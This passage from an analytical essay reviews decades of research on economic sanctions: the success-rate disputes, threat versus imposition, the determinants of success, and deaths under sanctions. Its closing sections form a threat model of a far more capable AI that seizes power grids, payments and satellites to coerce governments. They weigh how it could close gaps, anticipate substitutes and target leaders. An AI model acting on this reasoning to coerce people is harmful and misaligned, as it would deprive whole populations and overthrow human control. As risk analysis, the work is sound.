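| 2 | Unclear, possibly to some extent | Little or nothing |
| 3 | Partly | A substantial amount |
| 4 | Largely or entirely | The decisive part |

Multiplying the two scores gives a number from 1 to 16, and 9 or more counts as a success. Because 4 × 2 is only 8, this rule is the same as requiring a score of at least 3 on each scale.

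The United States and the British Commonwealth imposed sanctions on South Africa from 1985 to 1991 to end apartheid. Apartheid ended, so the result scores 4. Hufbauer and colleagues judge that sanctions contributed substantially, which scores 3. The product is 12, which counts as a success. If they had judged that sanctions contributed little, the contribution would have scored 2, and the product of 8 would have counted as a failure. Choosing between 2 and 3 is not easy, because lenders and investors also seem to have been avoiding South Africa for their own reasons.

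In Haiti the coercers also got what they wanted when General Raul Cédras lost power in 1994, so the result scores 4. But American troops had to remove him, and the sanctions had driven desperate Haitians to flee to the United States, so the sanctions' contribution scores 1. The product of the two scores is 4, which makes the case a failure.

Hufbauer and colleagues base the scores largely on earlier scholars' conclusions about each case, and they acknowledge that scoring still requires a good deal of judgement. The labels have also changed. In the 1990 edition, a contribution of 3 was "modest" rather than "substantial", so a success could be a case in which the coercer achieved part of its aim with modest help from sanctions.

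### The results by edition

The first full edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in 1985, covered 103 episodes. The second, in 1990, had 115 by Pape's count, of which 40 (35 per cent) were successes. The published rate is 34 per cent, or 41 out of 120, because five cases, including one success, are listed under two aims and counted twice. The 2007 edition split its 174 cases into 204 observations, and the success rate was again 34 per cent.

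| Coercer's aim | Successes, 1990 edition | Rate | Successes, 2007 edition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 17 of 51 | 33% | 22 of 43 | 51% |
| Destabilise or change the government | 11 of 21 | 52% | 25 of 80 | 31% |
| Stop a minor military adventure | 6 of 18 | 33% | 4 of 19 | 21% |
| Weaken military potential | 2 of 10 | 20% | 9 of 29 | 31% |
| Other major change | 5 of 20 | 25% | 10 of 33 | 30% |
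| All | 41 of 120 | 34% | 70 of 204 | 34% |

The 2007 figures fit the idea that small demands succeed more often than large ones, but in the 1990 figures the aim with the highest success rate was overthrowing a government. Part of the change comes from how the 2007 edition sorted cases. It put nuclear proliferation, which the 1990 edition gave as an example of a modest demand, under military potential, and it grouped demands for democracy and broad human rights reforms with attempts to bring down governments. The overall success rate hardly changed, but the rate for each type of demand depends heavily on how one sorts the demands.

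### Pape's recount

Pape applied the narrower definition described earlier, which excludes trade disputes and economic warfare and credits sanctions only if nothing else explains the concession better. Many targets also faced military pressure. If a target conceded long after the sanctions began but shortly after a military threat, he assumed that the threat caused the concession, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time. If the two pressures came within days of each other and no such statements existed, he called the case indeterminate.

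| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military defeat | 6 | Argentina in the Falklands, 1982 |
| Threat of superior force | 7 | Rhodesia, 1979 |
| Foreign-sponsored coup or assassination | 5 | Iran, 1953 |
| No meaningful concession | 8 | Arab oil embargo, 1973–1974 |
| Trade dispute | 6 | Peru's seizure of an American oil company's assets, 1968 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | Lesotho, 1986 |
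| Success | 5 | Nepal, 1989–1990 |

Some form of force thus accounts for 18 of the 40 cases. The five that Pape accepted as successes are mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem in 1979, and El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. South Korea gave up buying a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. After India partly closed the border, Nepal got a new government that agreed to consult India on defence.

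He has doubts about four of these, all except the Canadian case. He sees no evidence that the Soviet Union or El Salvador had wanted to do anything else, calls the reasons for South Korea's decision "quite unclear", and treats Nepal's change of government as mainly a domestic crisis. He credits sanctions more generously when force was absent than when it was present.

Five successes out of 115 is 4.3 per cent, the source of his well-known claim that sanctions work less than 5 per cent of the time. But he argues that 30 of the 115 cases do not belong in the dataset. Dividing by the remaining 85 gives 6 per cent, or 9 per cent if the three indeterminate cases count as successes. These figures are better because they use the same definition for successes and failures.

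Some advocates of sanctions thought that several of the 18 cases would have succeeded if the coercer had waited longer before using force. Pape found that the five successes and three indeterminate cases took 14 months on average, while those decided by force lasted 30 months. Impatience therefore probably doesn't explain why the sanctions failed, though the targets in the longer cases may have been more stubborn from the start.

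### Rhodesia in both codings

In November 1965 Rhodesia's white minority government, under Ian Smith, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Britain banned almost all trade with Rhodesia, and the UN Security Council called on other countries to do the same. The government gave up power in December 1979. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted the sanctions as a success, so they must have scored both the result and the contribution at 3 or more. They estimated that the sanctions cost Rhodesia 13 per cent of its national product, one of the largest losses in the dataset.

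Pape disputes the argument that sanctions helped the guerrillas to recruit by weakening Rhodesia's economy and putting black Rhodesians out of work. He says the economy shrank by 5 per cent in the first year but then grew by almost 8 per cent a year until 1974. Between 1965 and 1975 black employment rose by 44 per cent, about as fast as the black population. The guerrillas became strong when China and the Soviet Union gave them more weapons and training and they could operate from Mozambique. Their numbers grew from under 100 in the early 1970s to 50,000 by late 1979. The government eventually had to call up as much as half of the white workforce, which damaged the economy far more than sanctions had. Pape therefore classifies the outcome as military coercion.

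His figures are a good answer to the argument about unemployment. But sanctions could still have harmed Rhodesia's economy, because an economy can grow by 8 per cent a year and still be smaller than it would have been with free trade. In 1978 the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, reported that economic decline was affecting Rhodesia's ability to fight, although it blamed the decline mainly on the war.

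If sanctions did leave the government with less money for its army, that might count as a substantial contribution under the first coding, which is enough for a 3. Pape would call it economic warfare and not count it as a success for sanctions. The two sides could therefore agree on the facts about Rhodesia and still disagree about the score. The 2007 edition's own assessment is somewhat mixed, since it lists Rhodesia among the cases in which a nationalist reaction seems to have blunted the sanctions.

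### Elliott's and Baldwin's replies

Elliott replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that Pape had tested a claim the book did not make, that sanctions alone can achieve major aims in place of force. The book had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, often alongside diplomacy, covert action or troops. She and Pape held similar views on whether sanctions alone can achieve major aims. The dataset's authors explained in an essay for Cato Unbound, an online debate magazine, that outcomes range from dismal failure to total victory. Because total victory is rare in diplomacy, they counted partial achievement of a goal as success.

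This is a fair defence of the dataset, but it weakens the usual reading of the 34 per cent figure. A government that wants to know whether a cut-off will work without military force needs a figure closer to Pape's.

In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (2000), Baldwin, whose broader idea of success Pape had rejected, objected to both ways of counting. He argued that a government cannot use a success rate to decide what to do unless it also knows what sanctions cost and how well the alternatives would work. Suppose a government values an aim at 100. Sanctions cost it 5 and succeed one time in five, while war costs 150 and always succeeds. Sanctions then bring an average net gain of 15 and war a net loss of 50, so sanctions are the better choice even though they usually fail. If the aim is worth 1,000, sanctions bring an average net gain of 195 and war a net gain of 850, so war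 is the better choice.

Pape said at the outset that he would not compare sanctions with war, because that would require studying how well force works too. Yet he made such a comparison when he concluded that sanctions were far from being a reliable alternative to force. Baldwin is right about the policy choice, but his argument does not raise the number of targets that obeyed, and the power of a chokepoint should be judged by that number.

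### Disputes over facts and over definitions

Several of the disagreements are about what happened. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted Taiwan as a success because in 1977 it dismantled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Pape points out that Taiwan continued the work in secret until 1988, by which time it had enough plutonium for at least ten weapons. The 2007 edition still describes the pressure on Taiwan as highly successful. In 1965 the United States made food aid to India conditional on farm reforms, but according to Pape the Indian government had already decided to make them. New documents could settle these disputes.

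The facts and the definitions are both in dispute in the Suez case. Pape attributes the British ceasefire to the Soviet nuclear threat, citing a telegram Eden sent the next day that mentions the danger of a major war but not money. Financial pressure better explains the withdrawal in December, but Pape considers the main crisis to have been over by then.

No document would settle whether a dispute over compensation for an oil company counts as a sanctions case, or whether sanctions must be sufficient by themselves to count as a success. The Iran hostage crisis is another example. In November 1979 the United States froze between $11 billion and $12 billion of Iranian assets. Iran released the American hostages in January 1981, under an agreement that returned $11.1 billion. Hufbauer and colleagues consider that the freeze played an important role in ending the crisis, while Pape regards the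 same exchange as the United States paying a ransom.

Pape rejected 35 cases, including six that he classed as trade disputes and 18 that he attributed to force. The disagreement over the six trade disputes is about definitions, as it is for many of the 18, because he does not count a case as a success if sanctions only contributed to the outcome. Most of the gap between 34 and 6 per cent therefore probably exists because the two sides were trying to measure different things.

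### Drury's reanalysis

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott also used their data to advise governments on how to make sanctions work. Malcolm Baldrige, President Reagan's commerce secretary, reportedly kept their "Nine Commandments" on an index card. Drury's *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1998) tested this advice on the same data using ordered logit, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of a better outcome while holding the others constant. The method is designed for outcomes that can be ranked but have no fixed distance between them, such as failure, partial success and success.

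Most of the relationships behind the advice were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could easily have produced them. Two held only under certain conditions. Sanctions imposed by several cooperating countries were less successful, but only when no international organisation took part. Countries that tried to rescue the target undermined the sanctions only if the target had originally depended on the coercer for its imports, which makes sense because a target that bought little from the coercer has little to replace.

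Drury took the success scores as given, so any errors in the coding carry over into his estimates. His results cast doubt on the advice, but they cannot show whether Rhodesia or Taiwan should count as a success.

Later research has not settled whether dependence on the coercer makes a target more likely to obey. *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?* (van Bergeijk and colleagues, 2019) compared 36 studies published between 1985 and 2018. The early studies found that sanctions succeeded more often when the two countries traded more, but later ones found strong effects in both directions. Very little of the effect remained after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Nearly all the research uses one of three datasets, so the studies are less independent than their number suggests.

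### Total control of a vital supply

Few of the cases counted in these rates involved near-total control of a vital supply. In 21 of the 40 successes claimed in 1990, the target lost less than 1 per cent of its national product. Many of those targets made minor concessions to avoid a minor loss, or a worse one later.

Pape found no statistically significant link between a target's economic losses and the success of sanctions. The target lost at least 4.6 per cent of its national product in only eight of his 85 valid cases. Two of the eight, Nepal and Lesotho, were successes or possible successes, a rate of 25 per cent. The rate among the other 77 was 6 per cent, even with the unclear cases included. But Nepal and Lesotho had the smallest losses of the eight, and the other six targets all held out or fell to force.

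Eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. If they were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3 and 65 per cent. National product is also a poor measure of the harm done by cutting off a vital supply. The dataset puts Germany's loss from the First World War blockade at 7.1 per cent of national product, and Suriname's from losing Dutch and American aid in the 1980s at 7.8 per cent, although only Germany went through a food shortage like the "turnip winter" of 1916–17.

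Iraq in the 1990s came closest to complete isolation on a large scale. By 1997, according to Pape, sanctions had cut its national product by 48 per cent for more than five years, and it had not given in. Hufbauer and colleagues, writing after the American invasion of 2003, concluded that control of Iraq's oil income, together with occasional military strikes, had given inspectors enough leverage to find and destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the invasion. The sanctions and strikes had therefore achieved disarmament but not a change of government, and for years outsiders could not tell that Iraq had disarmed.

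Even if total control usually succeeds, a list of sanctions might also show few of those successes. Pape suggested studying landlocked countries to see whether they adjust their policies to a powerful neighbour's wishes in advance. A government that depends on one road may never do anything that would make the neighbour close it. There would then be no demand, threat or closure to record, and the dataset would contain only the cases in which such a government misjudged its neighbour or decided to resist.

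## What larger datasets add

A target can also give way after a threat but before any sanction takes effect, and a list made up mostly of imposed sanctions will miss such cases. Suppose governments make 100 threats and 40 targets comply at once. The governments then impose sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those comply later. The success rate is 25 per cent (15 of 60) if only imposed sanctions count, but 55 per cent (55 of 100) if all threats count.

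The 25 per cent figure is accurate for imposed sanctions. But the 60 targets are a biased sample of all the targets that came under pressure, because the 40 readiest to yield had already given in before sanctions were imposed. If this selection effect is large, the 34 per cent that Hufbauer's team reported and Pape's figure of about 5 per cent both understate how often economic pressure works. To find out how large it is, researchers have had to look for threats as well as imposed sanctions.

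### Why a threat might be enough

Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) explains why many disputes should end at the threat of sanctions. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so both would do better to reach the same settlement without them. If each side knew how much the other could bear, and they could divide the disputed matter however they liked, coercers would make only threats that would work, and nobody would impose sanctions. In practice, a coercer may be unable to tell a stubborn target from one that is bluffing. The two sides may also not trust each other to keep a bargain, or the disputed matter may be impossible to divide.

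The data most scholars had been using contained hardly any of these threats. By Drezner's count, only 5 of the 116 cases in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* ended at the threat, and Hufbauer's team scored four of the five as complete successes. Both governments often have reason to keep such cases quiet. The target does not want its public to see it giving way, and the coercer may want to spare an ally embarrassment or to hide that it backed down. A more thorough search can change the results considerably. For Russia in the 1990s, an updated list from the institute behind that book had five cases, 40 per cent of them successful. Drezner had found 39, 59 per cent of them successful.

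He tested the argument on 195 American disputes over trade barriers, labour rights and environmental rules, where formal procedures make threats easy to identify. Most of these cases counted as successes only if the target changed its laws and then enforced them. The United States never imposed sanctions in 135 cases, and 67 per cent of those succeeded. It imposed sanctions in the other 60, and 42 per cent of those succeeded. The gap was widest for labour rights, where 58 per cent of cases without sanctions succeeded and none with sanctions did, though only seven cases reached sanctions. In environmental disputes, the success rate was 92 per cent without sanctions and 53 per cent with them.

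However, the 67 per cent overstates the chance that a threat will work, because it leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. By the same measure, threats in the example above would have a 100 per cent success rate, since the only cases that ended at that stage were the 40 successes. If each of Drezner's 60 sanctions followed a threat, then 90 of 195 threats worked, or 46 per cent, only slightly more than the 42 per cent for sanctions. In environmental disputes, threats did worse than sanctions, at 46 per cent against 53. His data still show a sizeable selection effect, because 59 per cent of all the disputes ended in success and a study of imposed sanctions alone would have found 42 per cent.

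### Threats and sanctions since 1945

Drezner's cases all involved one coercer and three kinds of regulation. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a much broader collection, TIES, with 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Researchers searched newspaper indexes and news archives, wrote a summary of each case and had coders score it. A threat must name the behaviour the coercer objects to but need only raise the possibility of sanctions, so a bill in a legislature can count. If the coercer never mentions the matter again, the case ends after a year.

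TIES allows several definitions of success, and the rate depends heavily on which one a researcher picks.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives way or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The coercer achieves more of its aims than the target does | 454 | 32% | 44% |

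The highest success rate is double the lowest, although all six describe the same events. Much of the gap depends on whether negotiated settlements count as successes, and in some of them the coercer may have conceded as much as the target. The rest depends on how to count 388 cases that were still going on or whose outcome the coders could not establish. Counting them all as failures probably understates the success rate, but leaving them out assumes that they succeed as often as the better-documented cases.

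These figures also give a rough measure of the selection effect. If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions had begun. Imposed sanctions therefore succeeded in 37 per cent of 845 cases, compared with 41 per cent for all cases. The gap is 4 percentage points, whereas in the example it was 30.

Many of the demands were small. In 672 cases, or 48 per cent, the dispute was only about trade, and Pape would have excluded most of these. The United States faced the most threats and sanctions, which is a sign of how many cases were quarrels between trading partners. Some of the demands unrelated to trade were small too. Of the 186 cases unrelated to trade between 2000 and 2005, 71 were American threats meant to get members of the International Criminal Court to sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution. Because TIES treats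 each target as a separate case, it counts this one policy 71 times and a demand to give up conquered territory only once.

The Global Sanctions Database is larger and more recent, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, but it omits threats that were never carried out, so it cannot correct for the selection effect. Its success ratings rely largely on official statements and press reports, so a government may improve its score by exaggerating what its sanctions achieved. In the first release, which covered cases through 2016, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. The decline may mean that sanctions became less effective, or that governments began to ask for more.

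### Whether threats work better than sanctions

In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) used TIES to follow the 625 threats with enough information from start to finish. They counted a success only when the target gave way at least partly, excluding settlements. The threat alone worked in 134 cases, or 21 per cent. Coercers carried out 285 of the 491 threats that failed and dropped the rest. Of the 285 sanctions imposed, 93 succeeded, or 33 per cent. By this count, a sanction was more likely to work than a threat.

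| | Threats | Targets that complied at once | Sanctions imposed | Targets that complied later | Success rate of imposed sanctions | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100 | 40 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 55% |
| Drezner | 195 | 90 | 60 | 25 | 42% | 59% |
| Morgan and Kobayashi | 625 | 134 | 285 | 93 | 33% | 36% |

A study of imposed sanctions alone would miss the difference between the last two columns, which is 17 points in Drezner's data and less than 4 in Morgan and Kobayashi's. Drezner's threats came from one powerful country with fixed procedures for carrying them out. TIES includes many looser threats, and coercers dropped about two-fifths of those that failed, which gives later targets a reason to wait and see whether sanctions follow.

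Morgan and Kobayashi also doubt the usual explanation of why threats work. They tested an influential model in which the coercer does not know whether its target is weak, and would give way under sanctions, or tough. Weak targets sometimes hold out in the hope that the coercer will take them for tough ones and back down. The model predicts that threats will work more often when the issue matters a great deal to the coercer, because the target then expects it to follow through, but in the data such threats worked less often. The model also predicts that coercers will impose sanctions less often when they would be very costly to the target, since a target that has defied such a serious threat is probably tough. In fact, coercers imposed them more often. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the two sides seem to take very little notice of each other.

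Their first result has a simpler explanation. They assumed that an issue mattered a great deal to the coercer if it concerned military action, territory or the supply of weapons to others. They also list all three as mattering a great deal to targets, but their analysis of threats does not adjust for the target's stake. Such threats may fail because C, the cost of conceding, is high, even if the target is watching the coercer closely.

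*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) measured the two sides' knowledge of each other more directly and found more support for the bargaining account. It mapped the world's alliances as a network and treated closeness in that network as a sign that a target could judge how determined the coercer was. Threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries were close and when the coercer was a democracy, whose leaders may pay a political price for backing down. Closeness could also help because a target finds it easier to believe a friendly government's promise to stop.

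### Which conditions predict success

Researchers have proposed many conditions that make sanctions succeed, and most of these have some support in the data, partly because a statistical result can depend on which other factors the researcher includes. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors from earlier research and ran a regression of the same kind as Drury's for each of the 262,143 (2¹⁸ − 1) possible combinations. They used an earlier version of TIES that covers 1971 to 2000 and counted settlements as successes.

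Both threats and imposed sanctions were consistently more likely to succeed when the economic cost to the target was major or severe, or when an international organisation was involved. The number of coercers made no consistent difference, so an organisation seems to add something beyond extra members. Drury had found a similar pattern in the older data.

The finding that cost matters fits the inequality, because raising H makes it easier for qH to exceed C. But coders estimated the costs from news reports and histories, and a coder who knows that the target gave way may be more likely to call the pressure severe. Walentek and colleagues also found that threats work better when the expected cost is higher, but they used the same coding, so their result is not independent confirmation.

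For most other factors, the result depended on the combination of factors tested. Neither an alliance between the two countries nor the cost to the coercer had a consistent effect. Some factors had opposite effects before and after sanctions were imposed. Threats to cut off aid or freeze assets succeeded less often than other threats, but sanctions of this kind succeeded more often than others once in force. Bapat and colleagues suspect that the selection effect explains such reversals. In their example, offering a reward helps a threat succeed, but rewards look useless once sanctions are in force because the offers that remain are those that were too small to persuade the target.

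In *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) compared 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018, instead of running new regressions on the cases. The estimates concerned three factors: how much the two countries had traded before the sanctions, how good their relations had been, and how long the sanctions lasted.

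To look for publication bias, Demena and van Bergeijk examined how the estimates varied with their precision. If researchers publish everything, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true effect. If weak results go unpublished, imprecise estimates will appear only when they happen to be large, so the least precise studies will report the strongest effects. This pattern appeared for all three factors, modestly for trade and duration and substantially for prior relations.

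They then estimated what a study with the field's most common features would find without the bias.

| Factor | Number of estimates | Average published effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trade beforehand | 174 | −0.203 | 0.111 |
| Better relations beforehand | 83 | 0.400 | 0.695 |
| Longer duration | 77 | −0.440 | −0.012 |

A positive number means the factor makes success more likely. Demena and van Bergeijk conclude that sanctions work best when they are quick and target friendly states and close trading partners. Their finding on relations supports Drezner's earlier argument that coercers do better against allies, although Bapat and colleagues had found no consistent effect for formal alliances.

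The other two results are less reliable. After the correction, the effect of trade changes sign and the effect of duration almost disappears. Some studies measured trade as a share and others as a volume, so the combined figure has no clear unit. The duration result has a further problem. Coercers normally lift sanctions that have worked and keep those that have not, so successful sanctions would tend to be short even if time made no difference to a target's decision.

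Even leading journals have published contradictory results on these factors. Part of the disagreement comes from the data, since studies using TIES find weaker effects than those using the Hufbauer team's dataset. The researchers' backgrounds also seem to matter. Those at American institutions reported stronger effects for all three factors, and political scientists reported stronger effects than economists for duration and relations. After four decades of research, the claim that heavy costs make compliance more likely is safer than any estimate of the size of that effect.

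### Deaths under sanctions

These datasets record what governments conceded, but sanctions can do great harm whether or not a government concedes. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025, the economists Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimated that unilateral sanctions, those imposed without the United Nations, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, similar to estimates of the yearly toll of armed conflict. The effect was largest for children under five, whose death rate rose by about 9 per cent, while that of people aged 60 to 80 rose by about 2 per cent.

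The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 368,000 to 761,000 deaths. It allows for chance variation but not for other causes of the deaths, which are the main reason to doubt the estimate. Governments under sanctions are often fighting a war or ruining their own economies, and either can kill people in the year that sanctions begin. The three economists gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, and checked whether death rates were rising before sanctions began. These precautions address differences visible in the data, but not a sudden collapse that both provokes sanctions and raises mortality. Kramer's account of German hunger in the First World War raises the same difficulty for a single country.

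They found no effect for United Nations sanctions. This is surprising if lost trade causes the deaths, because those sanctions bind every member state. The reason may be that many are arms embargoes or measures against named individuals, which do not restrict ordinary trade. Weisbrot co-directs an American think tank that has long opposed broad sanctions, so independent checks would be valuable.

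Even if the true figure is well below the estimate, sanctions have killed a great many people who had no say in their governments' actions. The study did not test whether the deaths led to concessions.

### What the records leave out

TIES includes only threats that left a public trace. Suppose 20 secret threats are added to the 100 in the example. If all 20 worked, the overall success rate rises from 55 to 62.5 per cent. If the coercers dropped all 20, it falls to 46 per cent. The rate for imposed sanctions stays at 25 per cent either way, and the public record would not show which had happened.

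A concession can also be short-lived. In 1990 the American government made a trade agreement with the Soviet Union conditional on Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to use force in Lithuania. Drezner cites this as an example of a successful threat, but in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital.

Deterred behaviour is even harder to count. American law threatens sanctions against countries that sponsor terrorism or explode nuclear devices, and most countries do neither. TIES records a case under such a law only when a country violates it. Morgan and colleagues explain that counting every country that complied would greatly overstate how well threats work, since most never intended to do these things. But the rule also leaves out any countries that wanted to do them and were deterred. Governments may also never make threats they expect to fail, which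 keeps those failures out of the data.

The coercers in these datasets are governments and intergovernmental organisations. The United States was the main coercer in nearly half of the TIES cases. These coercers give up trade of their own, and many answer to voters or exporters who want that trade back. An AI system that controlled a country's electricity, food and payments and needed nothing from its people would be unlike any of them.

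The pressure would also be outside the range of the data. TIES grades the cost to a target as minor, major or severe, and Bapat and colleagues combined the top two grades. A country in a sanctions-induced recession therefore gets the same code as one that has lost most of its food. They found that costly sanctions succeed more often than those with minor costs, but this cannot show whether a target under near-total deprivation would be even more likely to comply, or would fight, as Japan did in 1941.

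## Which historical obstacles would weaken for a far more capable AI

Suppose an AI far more capable than any person or government already controls several systems people depend on, such as electricity, payments and communications, in many countries. It can switch them off and, at least for a while, keep people from switching them back on. No such AI exists, and how one might gain this control is a separate question. The history of blockades is relevant to whether the control would make people obey.

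The argument must rely on an analogy between human coercers and a very different one, and some of its steps are stronger than others. The Western powers' airlift to West Berlin is a historical fact. The claim that a more capable coercer would have found some way to stop it is an inference. The further claim that an AI could have done so without risking a war it might lose is an assumption, with no historical evidence for or against it.

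### Conquests as evidence

Historical arguments about advanced AI often start with conquests. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than two hundred men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and through him gained command of an empire of millions. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used better ships and cannon to take ports around the Indian Ocean and extract payments from much larger states. In 1917 the Bolsheviks seized the telephone exchange, bridges and railway stations of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and rivals with more national support failed to organise a response. Each time, a small group with an edge in weapons, planning or organisation took a few points on which a larger society depended. An AI's edge over people might be much greater than Pizarro's over the Incas.

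These conquests show that numbers alone do not protect a society. But people cite them because they succeeded, so they give a skewed picture, just as studying only the cut-offs that ended in submission would. Portugal took Hormuz in 1515, but it had failed two years earlier to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century a great deal of pepper was again reaching Egypt by that route. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and thousands of the Incas' own subjects fought on his side. All these conquerors also used armed force and needed the people they conquered to farm, mine and pay taxes, so their success is poor evidence that a cut-off by itself would produce obedience.

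### Gaps, substitutes and smuggling

The Soviet Union left the air corridors to West Berlin open because closing them meant shooting down planes. A coercer that turns off a service through software does not have to choose between leaving a gap and using force, and it could look for gaps that human officials overlook. Incomplete control would probably be a smaller obstacle for a far more capable AI, then, if nearly everything vital runs on machines it can reach.

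That is a large assumption today. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a SANS Institute survey in which 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI to run or improve industrial processes. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to the control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent.

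Engineers can also bypass computer controls. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Repairs would have taken much longer if the hackers had wrecked the equipment. Some modern plants also lack manual controls or staff who know how to use them.

Substitution helped Britain survive two submarine campaigns. Farmers, for example, ploughed up pasture to grow grain. A more capable AI might foresee such substitutes and cut them off too. Controlling several systems at once would help, because the replacement for one often depends on another. A town without electricity can run its water pumps on diesel, but somebody has to order, pay for and deliver the diesel. Simultaneous shortages also do more harm than the same shortages would separately, as in Germany when the potato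 harvest failed during the blockade.

Substitution might not disappear, mainly because so much of it is local and physical. A farmer can slaughter a pig without a network connection, and grain in a barn will feed a village even if the banks are closed. Cities have much less to fall back on. An AI that forecasts better would make smaller mistakes than the German nutritionists of 1914 or the industry leaders of 2022, but it would still have to predict how millions of people would improvise.

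Evasion would become harder wherever it leaves a record. During the First World War, British agents copied shipping papers in neutral ports to find cargoes that were really going to Germany. An AI that could read payments, messages and shipping records might check every transaction. But people can stop leaving records. In 2026, tankers crossed the Strait of Hormuz at night with their location systems and their crews' phones switched off. Even if an AI spots a man smuggling a sack of potatoes, the coercer still needs guards to stop him, or robots in numbers that nobody has yet built.

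### The coercer's own weaknesses

Iran depended on the strait it was closing for its own oil exports, which gave the United States a way to retaliate. An AI would have no voters or exporters to complain, and it might prepare for years without anyone noticing. But its computers would need a great deal of electricity, as well as cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips. If it blacked out a region, it would have to keep its own sites there running, and the people it deprived would include the crews who repair its power lines. An AI would escape this obstacle altogether only if it needed nothing from people, which is a much stronger assumption than that it controls the grid.

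Disagreement among the Allies delayed food deliveries to Germany in early 1919, when France wanted German gold kept for reparations. Copies of a single AI might all have the same aim and never quarrel over the proceeds. They could still receive different information or instructions, especially if communication between them failed. Other companies and governments would also have their own AI systems, some of which might help the targets, so the copies could agree with each other and still face capable rivals.

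Greater capability may make a coercer's promises even harder to trust. After the American-Iranian understanding of June 2026 collapsed, Iran had little reason to trust another promise, but at least both governments expected to deal with each other again. An AI could earn some trust by restoring supplies promptly each time a target complied. It might also hand over something it could not easily take back, such as sole physical control of a dam.

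But promises are believable partly because somebody can punish whoever breaks them. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued is valuable to a company because it lets the company make promises that others will accept. Nobody could sue the AI or vote it out of office. Anyone who inspected its software would have to wonder whether the AI had prepared it for inspection. Human conquerors with this much power over their captives sometimes broke their word. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa after he had paid them an enormous ransom in gold and silver.

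People also resist pressure because it comes from outside. In 1974 the Dutch foreign minister refused to send Saudi Arabia even a conciliatory letter, in case it encouraged more demands. An AI that argued better than any diplomat might overcome such resistance, or word its demands so that nobody felt coerced. But people who know that an AI has cut off their water are unlikely to judge its arguments on their merits, so skill at persuasion would probably help it more before a cut-off than during one.

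### Satellites

Satellites are a chokepoint where several of these effects can be estimated. About 15,800 active satellites were in orbit in May 2026. GPS and other navigation satellites broadcast positioning signals and the exact time, and phone networks, stock exchanges and electricity grids all use the time signal. Suppose an AI controlled several hundred commercial satellites and could interfere with navigation signals, but controlled nothing on the ground.

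A far more capable AI could cause a great deal of disruption by interfering with satellite signals. Jamming and false GPS signals already affect more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly as a side effect of wars. Mobile networks would also be disrupted, because many of their base stations have to agree on the time to within a few millionths of a second, often using satellite signals. The AI could offer to stop if a government met its demands. This might work best in places such as the Pacific islands, where many people get their television by satellite and there are few undersea cables.

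A complete loss of GPS would cost the United States only about $1 billion a day by one estimate, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. Much of what the satellites do can be done in other ways. A good caesium clock can keep time accurately enough for about eight months without GPS, though the cheaper rubidium clocks last only about three days. American aviation authorities have kept a network of ground-based radio beacons as a backup for aircraft. Less than 5 per cent of the world's communications go by satellite.

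The targets' position would also improve over time. Operators could shut down a ground station that the AI was using, and as a last resort several governments could destroy the satellites. An AI with nothing on the ground could not launch replacements, while people could keep connecting backups. It could therefore easily cause disruption and coerce some targets for a while, but it could not gain lasting control.

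This conclusion holds only if the AI controls nothing else. Clocks and radio beacons need electricity, and repair crews need to communicate. If the AI also controlled the grid and the telephone cables, the backups might fail along with the satellites. Coercion through any group of chokepoints depends on whether the coercer can replace its losses faster than people can replace theirs.

### The inequality for an AI coercer

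A far more capable AI could greatly increase the harm H in the condition for conceding, qH > C. It could also make sure that the harm reached the people who decide whether to concede. In most of the historical cases, cabinet ministers still had enough to eat, but an AI that controlled payments and communications could cut them off personally, or offer to spare them.

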